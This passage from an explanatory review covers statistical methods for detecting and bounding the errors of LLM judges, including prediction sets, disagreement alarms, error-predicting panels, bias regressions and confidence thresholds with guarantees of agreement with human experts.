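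When the judges compared coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of all triples of summaries formed a cycle, depending on the judge. Across all four criteria, 33% to 67% of documents had at least one cycle. Gupta and Kumar take this as a sign that low averages hide concentrated problems, which the results support for Mistral but give little evidence of for Llama. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so Llama's rate of 0.8% means about 0.45 cycles per document. If those cycles fell at random, about 36% of documents would have at least one, close to the 33% observed. Mistral's rate of 4.1% would put at least one cycle in about 90% of documents if they fell at random, but only 50% had any. In Mistral's worst document, 30% of the triples formed cycles.

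Cycles in a judge's preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) can expose some errors, but their absence is weak evidence that the judge is right. A judge that always prefers the longer summary never produces a cycle, however wrong it is.

Gupta and Kumar's other test uses prediction sets, which are ranges of scores designed to contain the human score with a chosen probability, here at least 90% on average. They compare a judge's scores with human scores on half of the examples, find a gap large enough to cover the required share of them, and include in the set every score within that gap of the judge's score. If the gap is 2 and the judge gives 5 out of 5, the set is 3 to 5. A wider set means the judge's score is a less precise guide to the human score. The table shows the average number of scores in the set, out of five.

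| Judge | Relevance | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.17 | 4.51 | 4.76 | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.82 | 3.04 | 4.97 | 4.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.99 | 3.62 | 4.48 | 4.76 |
| Mistral Small | 3.06 | 4.47 | 4.98 | 4.99 |

The size of the sets depended more on the criterion than on the judge. For fluency and consistency with the source, the sets covered almost the whole scale, so the judges' scores barely narrowed down the human score. Even for relevance, the typical set contained three of the five scores. Having people grade fluency and consistency would have helped more than replacing one of these judges with another.

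Set width was much less useful for picking out individual errors. Over all judges and criteria, its rank correlation with the size of the judge's error was 0.576, but within a single criterion the correlation ranged from −0.01 to 0.34, so most of the overall figure reflects differences between criteria. This is because the gap is fixed for a given judge and criterion, so the width depends only on the judge's score. With a gap of 2, a score of 5 produces three possible values and a score of 3 produces five, whatever the summary contains. Setting the gap also requires human scores.

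### Alarms based on logical consistency

Disagreement can also prove that a group of judges falls short of a required standard. If two judges disagree on 36% of items, they cannot both be more than 82% accurate, by the same reasoning that limits the accuracy of one judge who reverses its choices.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to a separate standard for each kind of verdict. A developer might require every judge to be right on more than half of the items where A is truly better, and likewise for B and for ties. The method goes through every possible combination of counts for true As, Bs and ties in the test. If no combination would let all the judges meet the standard, the alarm goes off. The method needs no answer key and, in principle, never gives a false alarm.

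The paper's example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4 and by the benchmark's developers. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the two graders cannot both be more than 50% accurate on every kind of verdict, but the paper's own counts contradict this. If the developers' grades were all correct, GPT-4 would be right on 3 of 4 As, 10 of 18 Bs and all 3 ties, so both graders would be above 50% on every kind. This error does not affect the underlying logic. The two graders disagreed on nine of the 25 comparisons, which proves that they were not both more than 82% accurate.

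Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that the alarm does not go off when judges agree, even if they are all wrong, and that it cannot identify which judge is at fault. It also applies to a whole test, so developers cannot use it to choose which verdicts to escalate. It is probably best used as a quick check before trusting a panel on a new batch of inputs.

### Rare failures at MagicSchool

When real failures are rare, even an accurate grader mostly raises false alarms. Suppose one output in 1,000 is faulty, and a grader catches 95% of faulty outputs but wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. Among 100,000 outputs, it flags 95 real failures and 999 sound outputs, so fewer than one flag in ten is correct.

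MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had this problem with the graders that monitor its products. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe what the company changed. Their team had a second model re-examine 140,000 flags from six months of monitoring, and it failed to confirm 94% of them. The team then made three kinds of change to its 21 graders:

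- Most graders now run up to five times on the same output and flag it only if every run fails it.
- The team chose the underlying model separately for each grader.
- It softened many of the rubrics, for instance so that a grader fails only unambiguous violations.

On 2,482 artificial test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The team also wrote 570 cases with obvious failures to check that the graders still caught serious problems. The new graders caught all of them, whereas each old grader had caught between 73% and 100%.

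These are the company's own figures, and they probably overstate the improvement. The team adjusted the graders on the same test cases it used to report the results, and it checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand. At least 30 of the 43 correct flags were for malformed or cut-off responses, so we can infer little from them about how precise the graders are on failures that take more judgement to recognise, or how many borderline failures they miss.

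Rohlfs and colleagues did not test the changes separately, but the panels cannot explain all of the improvement, because the grader for reading level still runs only once and it went from flagging 11.3% of cases to none. Repeated runs also help less when their errors are correlated. If a single run wrongly flags 1% of sound outputs and the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the beta-binomial model predicts that a panel requiring all five runs to agree would still wrongly flag about 0.46%.

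Requiring unanimity also lets more faulty outputs through, because a single mistaken pass is enough to clear one. If each run independently catches 80% of a certain kind of failure, all five runs will flag only 33% of those failures. MagicSchool accepts this because its graders work after the fact and other safeguards operate in real time. Rohlfs and colleagues say the rule would not suit frontline moderation.

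When graders approve too much, it makes sense to reject an output even if only a minority of them reject it. AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, found that LLM judges nearly always approved outputs, right or wrong. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports that majority voting helped only slightly. AICET instead treats an output as invalid if at least 4 of 14 judges reject it. According to *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, this reduced the maximum error to 2.8%, and a correction fitted to human labels reduced it to 1.2%. A developer therefore needs some expert verdicts to learn which way the graders err before choosing how many must agree.

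## Can the regions of error be learned from data and described in words?

Low confidence or a split panel can mark a single verdict as doubtful, but neither shows what the doubtful verdicts have in common. A developer who knows that the grader fails on long answers, for instance, can escalate those answers or rewrite the rubric for them. With past verdicts from both the grader and experts, the developer can look for such patterns by training a model to predict errors, testing a list of suspected features, or searching for regions that nobody suspected.

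### Predicting each judge's errors

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, trained error predictors for ten LLM judges and used them to pick a different panel for each item. The judges scored summaries, and answers based on retrieved documents, for groundedness (whether the source supports the text), completeness and relevance. The system, LLM Jury-on-Demand, works as follows:

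1. Compute features of the source and the output, such as length, readability, the number of names and negations, and how close the embedding is to topics like law or sport.
2. Rescale the judge's score and the human score to run from 0 to 1.
3. Label the judge's score "good" if it lies within a set tolerance of the human score, and "bad" otherwise.
4. For each judge, task and criterion, train a model to predict the probability of "good" from the features. The model uses boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
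5. For a new item, choose the K judges with the highest predicted probabilities.
6. Average their scores, weighting each judge by its predicted probability.

When scores on a five-point scale are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a judge's 4 becomes 0.75 and a human's 5 becomes 1. The judge's score then counts as good if the tolerance is 0.25, but bad if it is 0. If three judges have predicted probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 and K is 2, the first two form the panel. Their weights are 0.8/1.5 ≈ 0.53 and 0.7/1.5 ≈ 0.47, so if they give scores of 4 and 5, their weighted average is about 4.5. The team chose K and the tolerances by testing many combinations on a validation set.

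The predictors use only the texts, so a developer can run them before paying for any judge. Li and colleagues report AUROC for two combinations of task and criterion, and it ranged from 0.61 to 0.78 depending on the judge. An AUROC of 0.75 is useful but modest. At that level, if a judge is wrong on 20% of items and the risk scores of right and wrong verdicts follow bell curves of equal width, escalating the riskiest 20% of items would catch about 45% of the errors.

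### How much the chosen panels gain

The table shows the correlation (Kendall's τ) between each method's scores and the reference scores, averaged over ten random splits of the data. The fixed panels use the same judges or weights for every item, and the last two columns give the results for whichever fixed panel and single judge did best.

| Task and criterion | Jury-on-Demand | Best fixed panel | Best single judge |
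|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, completeness | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Summaries, groundedness | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Summaries, relevance | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Answers, completeness | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Answers, groundedness | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Answers, relevance | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The paper claims the highest average in all six rows, but its results show it behind on the groundedness of summaries and only slightly ahead in most of the other rows.

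The one large gain, on the completeness of answers, comes from artificial scores. Few datasets have human ratings of completeness, so the team deleted sentences from reference answers and gave the shortened versions lower scores. This also made length, one of the predictor's features, a clue to the score. A judge that gives almost every answer the top score is "good" exactly when the answer is complete, so a predictor could use length to select whichever judge happens to give the right score. Such a gain would not carry over to real answers, which can be long and still leave out something important.

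The test items in these main results come from the same pooled datasets as the training items, so the results are weak evidence about new domains. A smaller experiment held out one data source at a time. Jury-on-Demand beat a fixed panel on all three sources for the relevance of retrieved text and on three of four for the groundedness of summaries. On the fourth, a set of news summaries, it scored 0.63 against the fixed panel's 0.68. This suggests that some of what the predictors learn carries over to new sources, although each held-out source involved the same task as the training data.

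### From a prediction to a description

A boosted-tree model can predict errors without producing a description of them that a developer could put in a rubric. For example, one of the most important features for predicting Gemini 2.5 Pro's reliability on summaries was the seventh principal component of the source text's embedding, which has no obvious meaning.

Removing groups of features did not show clearly which ones mattered. For summary completeness, the correlation was 0.488 with all the features, 0.487 without length and word counts, and 0.471 without embeddings. These differences are smaller than the usual variation between random splits. Features also overlap, so when one is removed, another can often supply the same information.

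Answer length was easier to interpret. All three judges that Li and colleagues examined closely did worse at checking the groundedness of long answers. This is largely because most short answers had reference scores of either fully grounded or severely ungrounded, which are easy to tell apart, while many long answers were scored as partly grounded. Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to give ungrounded answers full marks and did particularly badly on long ones. Escalating long answers would catch more errors, but length itself may not be what confuses the judges. A rubric that defines "partly grounded" more clearly might help more than asking for shorter answers.

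### Testing named features

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* starts from features that have names. Its model assumes that people and the judge both respond to the same underlying quality, and that the judge's score also shifts with other features of the answer:

judge's score = β × human score + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature, such as length, and each γ measures how much more the judge favours that feature than people do. A negative γ means that people value the feature more than the judge does. Both scores are on a continuous hidden scale, and cut-offs along it determine the rating that a person or judge gives.

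Nobody observes the human score directly, so the team fits the model by recording the probability that the judge assigns to each rating, converting these probabilities into a position on the hidden scale, and finding the values of β, γ and the cut-offs that best predict the human ratings. Suppose a judge gives an answer an 80% chance of passing, which is 1.39 in log-odds. If β is 1, the human cut-off is 0, γ for length is −0.5, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than average, the correction adds 0.5. The corrected log-odds are 1.89, which is an 87% chance that a person would pass the answer.

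The team started with 47 features. Some were simple counts, and an LLM scored others, such as creativity. The team then merged features that rose and fell together, which left 31 for BigGen Bench, where people rate answers against detailed rubrics, and 37 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The table gives the range of coefficients across six judges.

| Feature | BigGen Bench | Chatbot Arena |
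|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.83 to −0.39 | −2.05 to −0.54 |
| Creativity and engagement | 0.02 to 0.09 | −1.27 to −0.32 |
| Bold text | −0.08 to 0.01 | 0.25 to 0.77 |

Of these features, only length had a clear effect on both datasets, and people valued it more than any judge did. The results for creativity and bold text were clear only on Chatbot Arena, whose users often experiment with the models for fun. The gap in creativity appeared both for the three GPT judges, whose prompt did not mention creativity, and for the other three, which were prompted to consider it when needed.

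The finding on length can be consistent with the well-known tendency of LLM judges to prefer longer answers, because the coefficient compares the judge's preference with people's. A judge can favour long answers and still favour them less than Chatbot Arena's users do. Penalising length to make such a judge less biased would move it further from the human verdicts.

### Why a coefficient can mislead

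The length coefficients may also overstate any real difference in taste between the judge and people. The model assumes that the judge's scores differ from human scores only because of the listed features. If the judge also makes errors unrelated to those features, the regression compensates by giving more weight to other signs of what people like, which can include length.

Suppose quality and length correlate at 0.5, and a judge's score is the true quality plus a random error that varies as much as quality does. This judge has no length bias, but a linear version of the regression would still give length a coefficient of about −0.67, because length helps predict quality when the judge's score is unreliable. If the random error were half as large, the coefficient would be about −0.17.

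Less accurate judges should therefore tend to have larger coefficients. The results fit this pattern, since the coefficients of GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, are three to four times those of GPT-4.1 on all three Chatbot Arena features in the table. The paper warns that missing features can distort the estimates and that the estimates describe associations, not causes.

The regression can also point to the wrong feature. In one check, the team instructed GPT-4o-mini to give lower scores to answers with headers. The coefficient for headers moved from −0.36 to −1.01, but the coefficient for lists moved much further, from −0.17 to −3.06. A developer who saw only the coefficients would have concluded that the judge's main problem was with lists. A better test of cause is to add or remove headers in the same answers, leave everything else unchanged, and compare the new verdicts with the old ones.

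Finding features this way also takes many human verdicts. With roughly 280 ratings from BigGen Bench, a tenth of the data, the method found only 14% of the effects it found with all the data. With roughly 500 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, also a tenth, it found only 8%. With half the data, it found 60% and 46%, respectively. Correcting a judge's scores overall takes far fewer labels, and the paper reports that this correction, without any features, accounted for most of the improvement in predicting human ratings.

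### Bayesian and item response models

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose a family of Bayesian regression models for studying graders. One of them predicts a score from

baseline + grader + system + question + (grader × question).

The grader term measures how harsh or lenient a grader is overall. The last term measures whether the grader is unusually harsh or lenient on a particular question, after allowing for the question's difficulty. If we replace "question" with a type of input, such as a language or a topic, the last term measures divergence in that region.

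All of the paper's examples use simulated data about a fictional researcher called Florence, so they show how to use the models but are not evidence about real graders. In one example, agreement between graders is worse than chance, but it rises substantially after Florence adjusts for each grader's average harshness. The graders mostly agree on which answers are better but use different parts of the scale. This difference in scale use is much easier to correct than disagreement about particular inputs.

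A Bayesian model gives a range of plausible values for each effect, which helps to distinguish small effects from uncertain ones. Dubois and colleagues suggest treating a grader as equivalent to a person if the whole range lies between about −0.18 and 0.18 in log-odds. A shift of 0.18 would raise a 50% chance of passing to only 54.5%.

The models can also share information between groups, so that a few odd verdicts don't shift an estimate too far. Dubois and colleagues do this for groups of graders, but it works for regions too. Suppose a grader scores 0.5 points below experts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between regions' true gaps and 1 between items within a region. If ten verdicts in one region show an average gap of 1.5 points, the model estimates that region's gap at about 0.97. This is only about halfway from the general average to the observed gap, because ten verdicts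 are weak evidence. With 100 verdicts and the same observed gap, the estimate would be 1.4.

In another simulated example, Florence compares how strongly she and the autograder favour longer answers. The difference between their preferences measures the divergence. The autograder's preference for length would not prove a bias on its own, because longer answers may be better.

Item response models come from educational testing, where they estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Applied to grading, a simple version gives the log-odds that grader j passes answer i as

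a_j(θ_i − b_j),

where θ_i is the answer's quality, b_j is the grader's strictness, and a_j is how closely its verdicts follow quality. The model behind the SCUR risk score has a similar form. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and θ = 1, the chance of a pass is 62%. If the grader is one unit stricter on answers in Swahili, an equally good Swahili answer has a 38% chance. Testing specialists call such a gap differential item functioning, and they look for it to find exam questions that are unfair to one group.

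If a developer fits such a model only to verdicts from LLM judges, θ represents quality as those judges collectively rate it. A mistake that all of them share becomes part of θ and can't be detected from the fit. The model therefore needs some expert verdicts as a reference.

### Searching without a list of features

The methods above can find a named problem only if someone thought to measure it. Slice discovery methods search for groups of similar inputs with many errors. Two well-known examples from research on classifiers are Spotlight and Domino.

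Spotlight (d'Eon et al., 2021) searches a model's internal representation for an area where the average error is high. It adjusts the area's centre and size to maximise that error, while requiring the area to contain a minimum share of the data so that it doesn't shrink to a single bad case. It then reduces the weight of the inputs it has found and searches again. A person has to look at the inputs and work out what they have in common.

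Domino (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) also produces a description. It groups inputs by their embedding, their correct label and the model's prediction, so that the inputs in a group have similar content and the same type of mistake. The embedding places images and phrases in the same space, and Domino describes each group with the phrase closest to it. For a grader, the expert's verdict would serve as the correct label and the grader's verdict as the prediction.

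Like distance measures, both methods miss errors that the representation does not capture, such as wrong doses.

Newer techniques try to break the representation into concepts that people can name. To find concepts that separate an LLM's preferences from people's, a developer can:

1. Embed both answers in each comparison and subtract one embedding from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each difference as a combination of a few features from a long list.
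3. Have a language model read the comparisons in which a feature is strongest and suggest a name for it, such as "admits uncertainty".
4. Test whether the feature predicts the human choice and the LLM's choice differently.

A simpler approach is to show a language model some cases where the grader and experts agreed and some where they differed, and ask it how the two groups differ. Either way, the resulting description is a guess, because a language model can nearly always find some plausible difference between two sets of texts, even if they were split at random.

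### False findings from searching

Testing many features makes it likely that some will seem important by chance. If a developer tests 47 features unrelated to a grader's errors at the usual 5% significance level, 47 × 0.05 ≈ 2.4 will look significant on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 91%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 47 features, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/47 ≈ 0.0011. This keeps the chance of any false findings below 5%, but it misses many real effects.

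Developers who can tolerate a few false leads can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p_(i) ≤ 0.05 × i / m.

It then accepts that result and all those before it. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* uses the Benjamini-Yekutieli version, which is valid however the tests depend on one another. This version also divides the limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 4.4 for 47 tests. The limit is about 0.00024 for the smallest p-value, 0.00048 for the second smallest, and so on.

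For GPT-4.1 on BigGen Bench, the correction reduced the number of features significant at the 5% level from 12 of 31 to one, length. For GPT-4.1-nano on Chatbot Arena, the number fell from seven of 37 to three. Some of the lost effects may be real. When the team repeated the Chatbot Arena analysis on non-technical questions alone, the length coefficient for one judge, Selene-1-Mini, changed only from −1.17 to −1.25, but the smaller sample made it too uncertain to remain significant.

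A correction for multiple testing works only if it includes every comparison made. Developers often look at many charts, try several thresholds for "long", and formally test only the most striking pattern. Slice discovery has the same problem on a larger scale, because it compares a huge number of possible groups before reporting one.

### Checking a region on fresh verdicts

The safest way to test a region found by searching is to collect new expert verdicts or set some aside before the search. Suppose a grader errs on 10% of items in every region, and a developer examines 100 separate regions with 30 judged items each. The worst region will typically show about eight errors, or 27%, by chance. The developer should expect about three errors on 30 new items from that region.

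A useful check fixes the details in advance:

1. Write the region as a rule that someone can apply without seeing either verdict, such as "the answer gives a dose in milligrams".
2. Apply the rule to the fresh items.
3. Compare the grader's error rate inside the region with its rate outside.
4. Correct for the number of regions that reached this stage.

If the grader errs on 10% of items elsewhere, the developer might accept the region if at least seven of 30 fresh items are errors. A region with the same 10% error rate would pass this test only 2.6% of the time, while one with a true error rate of 30% would pass 84% of the time. With five candidate regions, the Bonferroni limit on false acceptances is 1% for each, which raises the requirement to eight errors and lowers the chance of accepting a region with a 30% error rate to 72%. Confirming that a region is worse than average takes fewer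 verdicts than guaranteeing a maximum error rate within it.

Some rules, such as "the answer is creative", are hard to apply consistently because the result depends on who decides. If an LLM applies the rule, the region contains whatever that LLM labels creative. Mislabelled items also dilute the region's measured error rate. If a third of the items placed in the region don't belong there, and the grader errs on 30% of the items that do belong and 10% of those that don't, the measured rate will be about 23%.

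Like any test examples, the fresh items should come from different questions, preferably from a different source, and they are a fair test only once.

A confirmed region of error can also stop applying when the prompt changes. Li and colleagues removed the list of valid scores from the prompt and had Gemini 2.5 Pro score 495 summaries again. For 56 of them (11%), the model's score matched the reference score under only one of the two prompts.

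## Can a flag be turned into a guarantee of agreement?

Escalating doubtful verdicts and cases from known problem regions should improve the verdicts that remain, but the developer still does not know how often experts would agree with them. Selective evaluation is meant to guarantee a minimum rate of agreement with experts. The developer uses an expert-judged calibration set to choose a confidence threshold, then accepts the grader's verdicts above it and escalates the rest.

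If the threshold is the lowest at which accepted calibration cases reach the target agreement rate, agreement on new cases falls short of the target about half the time, because the calibration cases may have reached it by luck. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tried this approach with GPT-4, and it met the target in 47.5% of runs on one dataset and 54.4% on another. Their own method adds a safety margin.

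### The guarantee and the threshold tests

For a confidence threshold λ, the guarantee is

P(judge's verdict = human verdict | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α,

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The developer chooses both numbers. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, at least 90% of accepted verdicts agree with people, unless the developer was unlucky with the calibration set, which has a probability of at most 10%. If several people judged an item, the human verdict is the majority's.

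The threshold comes from a sequence of tests:

1. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999. Count the calibration cases above it (n) and the disagreements among them (k).
2. Find the highest true disagreement rate that would still produce k or fewer disagreements with probability at least δ. This is an exact upper bound from the binomial distribution.
3. If the bound is at most α, lower the threshold and test again.
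4. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

In this invented example, α and δ are both 0.1.

| Threshold | Cases accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 300 | 24 | 8.0% | 10.4% | Fail |

The developer uses a threshold of 0.90, even though the observed disagreement rate at 0.85 is also below 10%. Testing many thresholds would normally require a correction such as Bonferroni's, but testing them in a fixed order makes that unnecessary. The procedure can choose an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it reaches passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. At these settings, a threshold needs at least 22 accepted cases to pass, even with no disagreements.

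### Confidence from simulated annotators

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but a poor score means that few cases are accepted. Jung and colleagues compute their score by having the judge imitate several annotators. They put five examples of one annotator's preferences into the prompt, record the judge's probability for each answer, and repeat this for five annotators. The judge chooses the answer with the highest average probability, and that average is its confidence. If the five simulations give answer A probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.75, the judge chooses A with a confidence of 0.74.

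On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat answers, this method reduced GPT-4's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC for separating correct verdicts from errors from 0.642 to 0.723. When the team replaced the annotators' choices in the prompts with random ones, the calibration error was still only 0.113 and the AUROC 0.705. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating real people.

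### From cheap judges to strong ones

A cascade starts with a cheap judge and sends a case to a stronger one when the first judge's confidence falls below a threshold. Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. They calibrated each judge only on the cases that earlier judges left undecided, and gave each an equal share of δ. With three judges and δ = 0.1, each judge's threshold has at most a 0.033 probability of failing, so the chance that any of them fails is at most 0.1. If every judge's disagreement rate is below α, the cascade's rate is too, because it is a weighted average of theirs.

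The table compares the cascade with accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever the probability GPT-4 assigns to that verdict reaches the target. Each result averages 1,000 random splits of the data, with δ = 0.1 and 500 calibration cases (392 for Auto-J).

| Dataset | Target agreement | Cascade: coverage | Cascade: runs meeting target | GPT-4's probability: coverage | GPT-4's probability: runs meeting target |
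|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Auto-J (chat answers) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 72.0% | 2.4% |

The cascade met the target in just over 90% of runs on each dataset, in line with the guarantee at δ = 0.1, but 37% to 57% of cases still need a person.

The savings depend on the settings. With an 80% agreement target on Chatbot Arena and one prompt per judge, the cascade covered 77.6% of cases at 21.5% of the API cost of running GPT-4 on everything. Its accepted verdicts agreed with people 80.2% of the time, against 77.8% for GPT-4 on all cases. A cascade without GPT-4 covered 68.3% of cases at 12.6% of the cost of running GPT-4 on everything. But with an 85% target and five simulations per judge, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as one GPT-4 call per case, and the extra simulations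 raised coverage only from 60.9% to 63.2%. These costs include only calls to OpenAI's models, not the people who judge the remaining cases.

The people who receive escalated cases will often disagree with one another. On a sample from Chatbot Arena, an average of 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority on accepted cases, compared with 81.5% on escalated ones. Escalation therefore sends people many cases that have no clear answer. The annotators were not specialists, so the coverage figures may not carry over to expert verdicts.

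Several papers from 2026 extend the approach. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* replaces simulated annotators with a learned confidence score and reports that more runs meet the target on all four datasets. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, an unsure judge first searches the web and abstains only if it is still unsure. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* handles choices among several answers by first making a shortlist that is likely to contain the one people prefer.

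### Conformal prediction for scores

Conformal prediction, the method behind Gupta and Kumar's prediction sets, can turn a judge's score into a range that probably contains the expert's score. In its simplest form, the range is the judge's score plus or minus a fixed amount. To choose that amount, the developer measures the gap between the judge's and the expert's scores on each of n examples, sorts the gaps from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

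With 99 examples and α = 0.1, that is the 90th smallest gap. If the new case comes from the same source as the examples, its gap is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that its gap is among the 90 smallest, and if it is, the range contains the expert's score. This holds however the judge works and however its errors are distributed.

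Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared nine conformal methods in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*. Most of these methods adjust the range for each item using the probabilities that the judge gives to each rating. With GPT-4o mini as the judge and the method they found best balanced, about 90% of ranges on SummEval contained the average human score. On a scale from 1 to 5, the typical range was 0.7 points wide for consistency, 0.9 for fluency, 2.0 for relevance and 2.6 for coherence.

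The ranges for fluency are narrow, although Gupta and Kumar's sets for the same judge and criterion covered nearly the whole scale. Their method centres each set on the judge's raw score, and in the experiments by Sheng and colleagues GPT-4o mini's raw fluency scores were off by about two points on average. The newer method learns where the human scores usually lie. The midpoints of its ranges had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the human scores, so the ranges are probably narrow mostly because people give most summaries similar fluency scores. A narrow range can therefore be accurate without showing that the judge can tell good outputs from bad ones.

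On four reasoning datasets with about 200 examples each, only 84% to 86% of the same method's ranges contained the human score. Sheng and colleagues attribute the low figures to the small calibration sets. But the ranking argument holds for any number of examples, and the figures are averages over 30 random splits, so their use of the method may not have met the argument's conditions. Extending each range to the nearest possible ratings, for example from 2.2–3.9 to 2–4, raised the figures to between 87% and 90%.

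### SCOPE

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies a related method to choices between two answers. The judge sees the answers in both orders, and SCOPE averages the two probabilities it gives answer A. Uncertainty is the entropy of that average, and it is highest when the average is 0.5. A judge that gives A a probability of 0.95 in one order and 0.15 in the other averages 0.55, so its position bias produces high uncertainty.

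SCOPE then accepts as many cases as it can while the calibration set satisfies

errors among accepted cases ≤ α × (accepted cases) − 1.

The −1 is there because the next case might be an error. With α = 0.1 and 200 accepted cases, SCOPE allows 19 errors, whereas the binomial test in *Trust or Escalate* allows 14 at δ = 0.1. SCOPE can allow more because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the error rate on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, but a developer has only one. With a specialised judge on MT-Bench, the error rate averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between splits, so many splits must have exceeded 10%.

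The table gives SCOPE's coverage at α = 0.1 for two of the four main judges. The last column applies a result from *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026). If a judge's average error rate is μ, any valid rule must abstain on at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of cases, and reaching that minimum requires perfect error detection.

| Benchmark | Judge | Error rate on all cases | SCOPE's coverage | Highest possible coverage |
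|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Qwen2.5 7B | 26.2% | 24.6% | 82% |
| MT-Bench | Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 54.3% | 85% |
| RewardBench | Qwen2.5 7B | 19.3% | 59.4% | 90% |
| RewardBench | Llama 3.1 70B | 12.0% | 93.5% | 98% |
| Chatbot Arena | Qwen2.5 7B | 23.4% | 43.0% | 85% |
| Chatbot Arena | Llama 3.1 70B | 19.0% | 58.3% | 90% |

On MT-Bench, the Llama and Qwen judges are almost equally accurate, but Llama's coverage is more than twice Qwen's because its uncertainty score better separates errors from correct verdicts. On the harder JudgeBench, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge covered only 11.4% of cases.

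Badshah and colleagues report up to 3.2 times the coverage of Jung and colleagues' *Trust or Escalate* on MT-Bench. The comparison is not quite fair, since the two guarantees differ in strength. Badshah and colleagues also measured the older method's confidence by counting the votes of five simulations, which gives only three possible values, whereas Jung and colleagues average the probabilities.

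SCOPE needs few labels but depends on their quality. Coverage was close to its final level with 200 to 500 calibration cases. When the team flipped 10% of the calibration labels at random, the 14-billion-parameter judge's coverage on MT-Bench fell from 51% to 14%, and at 15% it fell to zero. The noise ceiling applies here too. If single experts depart from the consensus on a random 15% of items, no threshold can guarantee 90% agreement with them.

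### How many expert labels a guarantee takes

Suppose a developer has fixed a threshold and wants to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of accepted verdicts are wrong. Experts judge n accepted cases drawn at random and agree with the grader on all of them. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of full agreement would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. A plan that allows one disagreement needs 93 cases, and one that allows two needs 124. The developer has to choose the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the test passes makes a false pass more likely.

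Guaranteeing each of 20 regions separately takes 20 × 59 = 1,180 cases, which is too few to make all 20 claims at once. If every region had an error rate of 5%, the chance that at least one would pass its test would be about 63%. A Bonferroni correction raises the requirement to 117 cases per region, or 2,340 in total.

These are minimums, and good graders will often fail the test. A grader with a true error rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of having no disagreements in 59 cases. If it had that rate in all 20 regions, it would fail in about nine of them.

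### One bad region inside a valid guarantee

All the guarantees so far concern the average over accepted cases. In this invented example, a grader is confident but usually wrong about answers that state a drug dose. The table shows the accepted cases in the calibration set.

| Accepted cases | Number | Disagreements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without a dose | 470 | 19 | 96% |
| Answers with a dose | 30 | 21 | 30% |
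| All | 500 | 40 | 92% |

The upper bound on the overall disagreement rate is 9.8% at δ = 0.1, so the developer can correctly guarantee 90% agreement. But experts reject 70% of the accepted verdicts on doses.

*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) reports a milder version of this in a system that suppresses false alarms in intensive care. The system met its 5% risk limit overall, but the risk was 7.5% in the about 6% of cases that lacked a usable pulse signal, compared with 2.9% when all the signals were present.

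Without assumptions about the data, no method can usefully guarantee the same reliability for every input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) shows that such a method would have to give ranges of infinite average length. A developer can only ask for guarantees on groups of inputs large enough to test.

### Separate thresholds for each group

The direct remedy is to calibrate each group separately. In the example, no threshold is likely to pass for answers with doses, so the developer would escalate all of them and lose only 6% of the accepted cases. Separate calibration requires naming the group in advance or finding it in other data.

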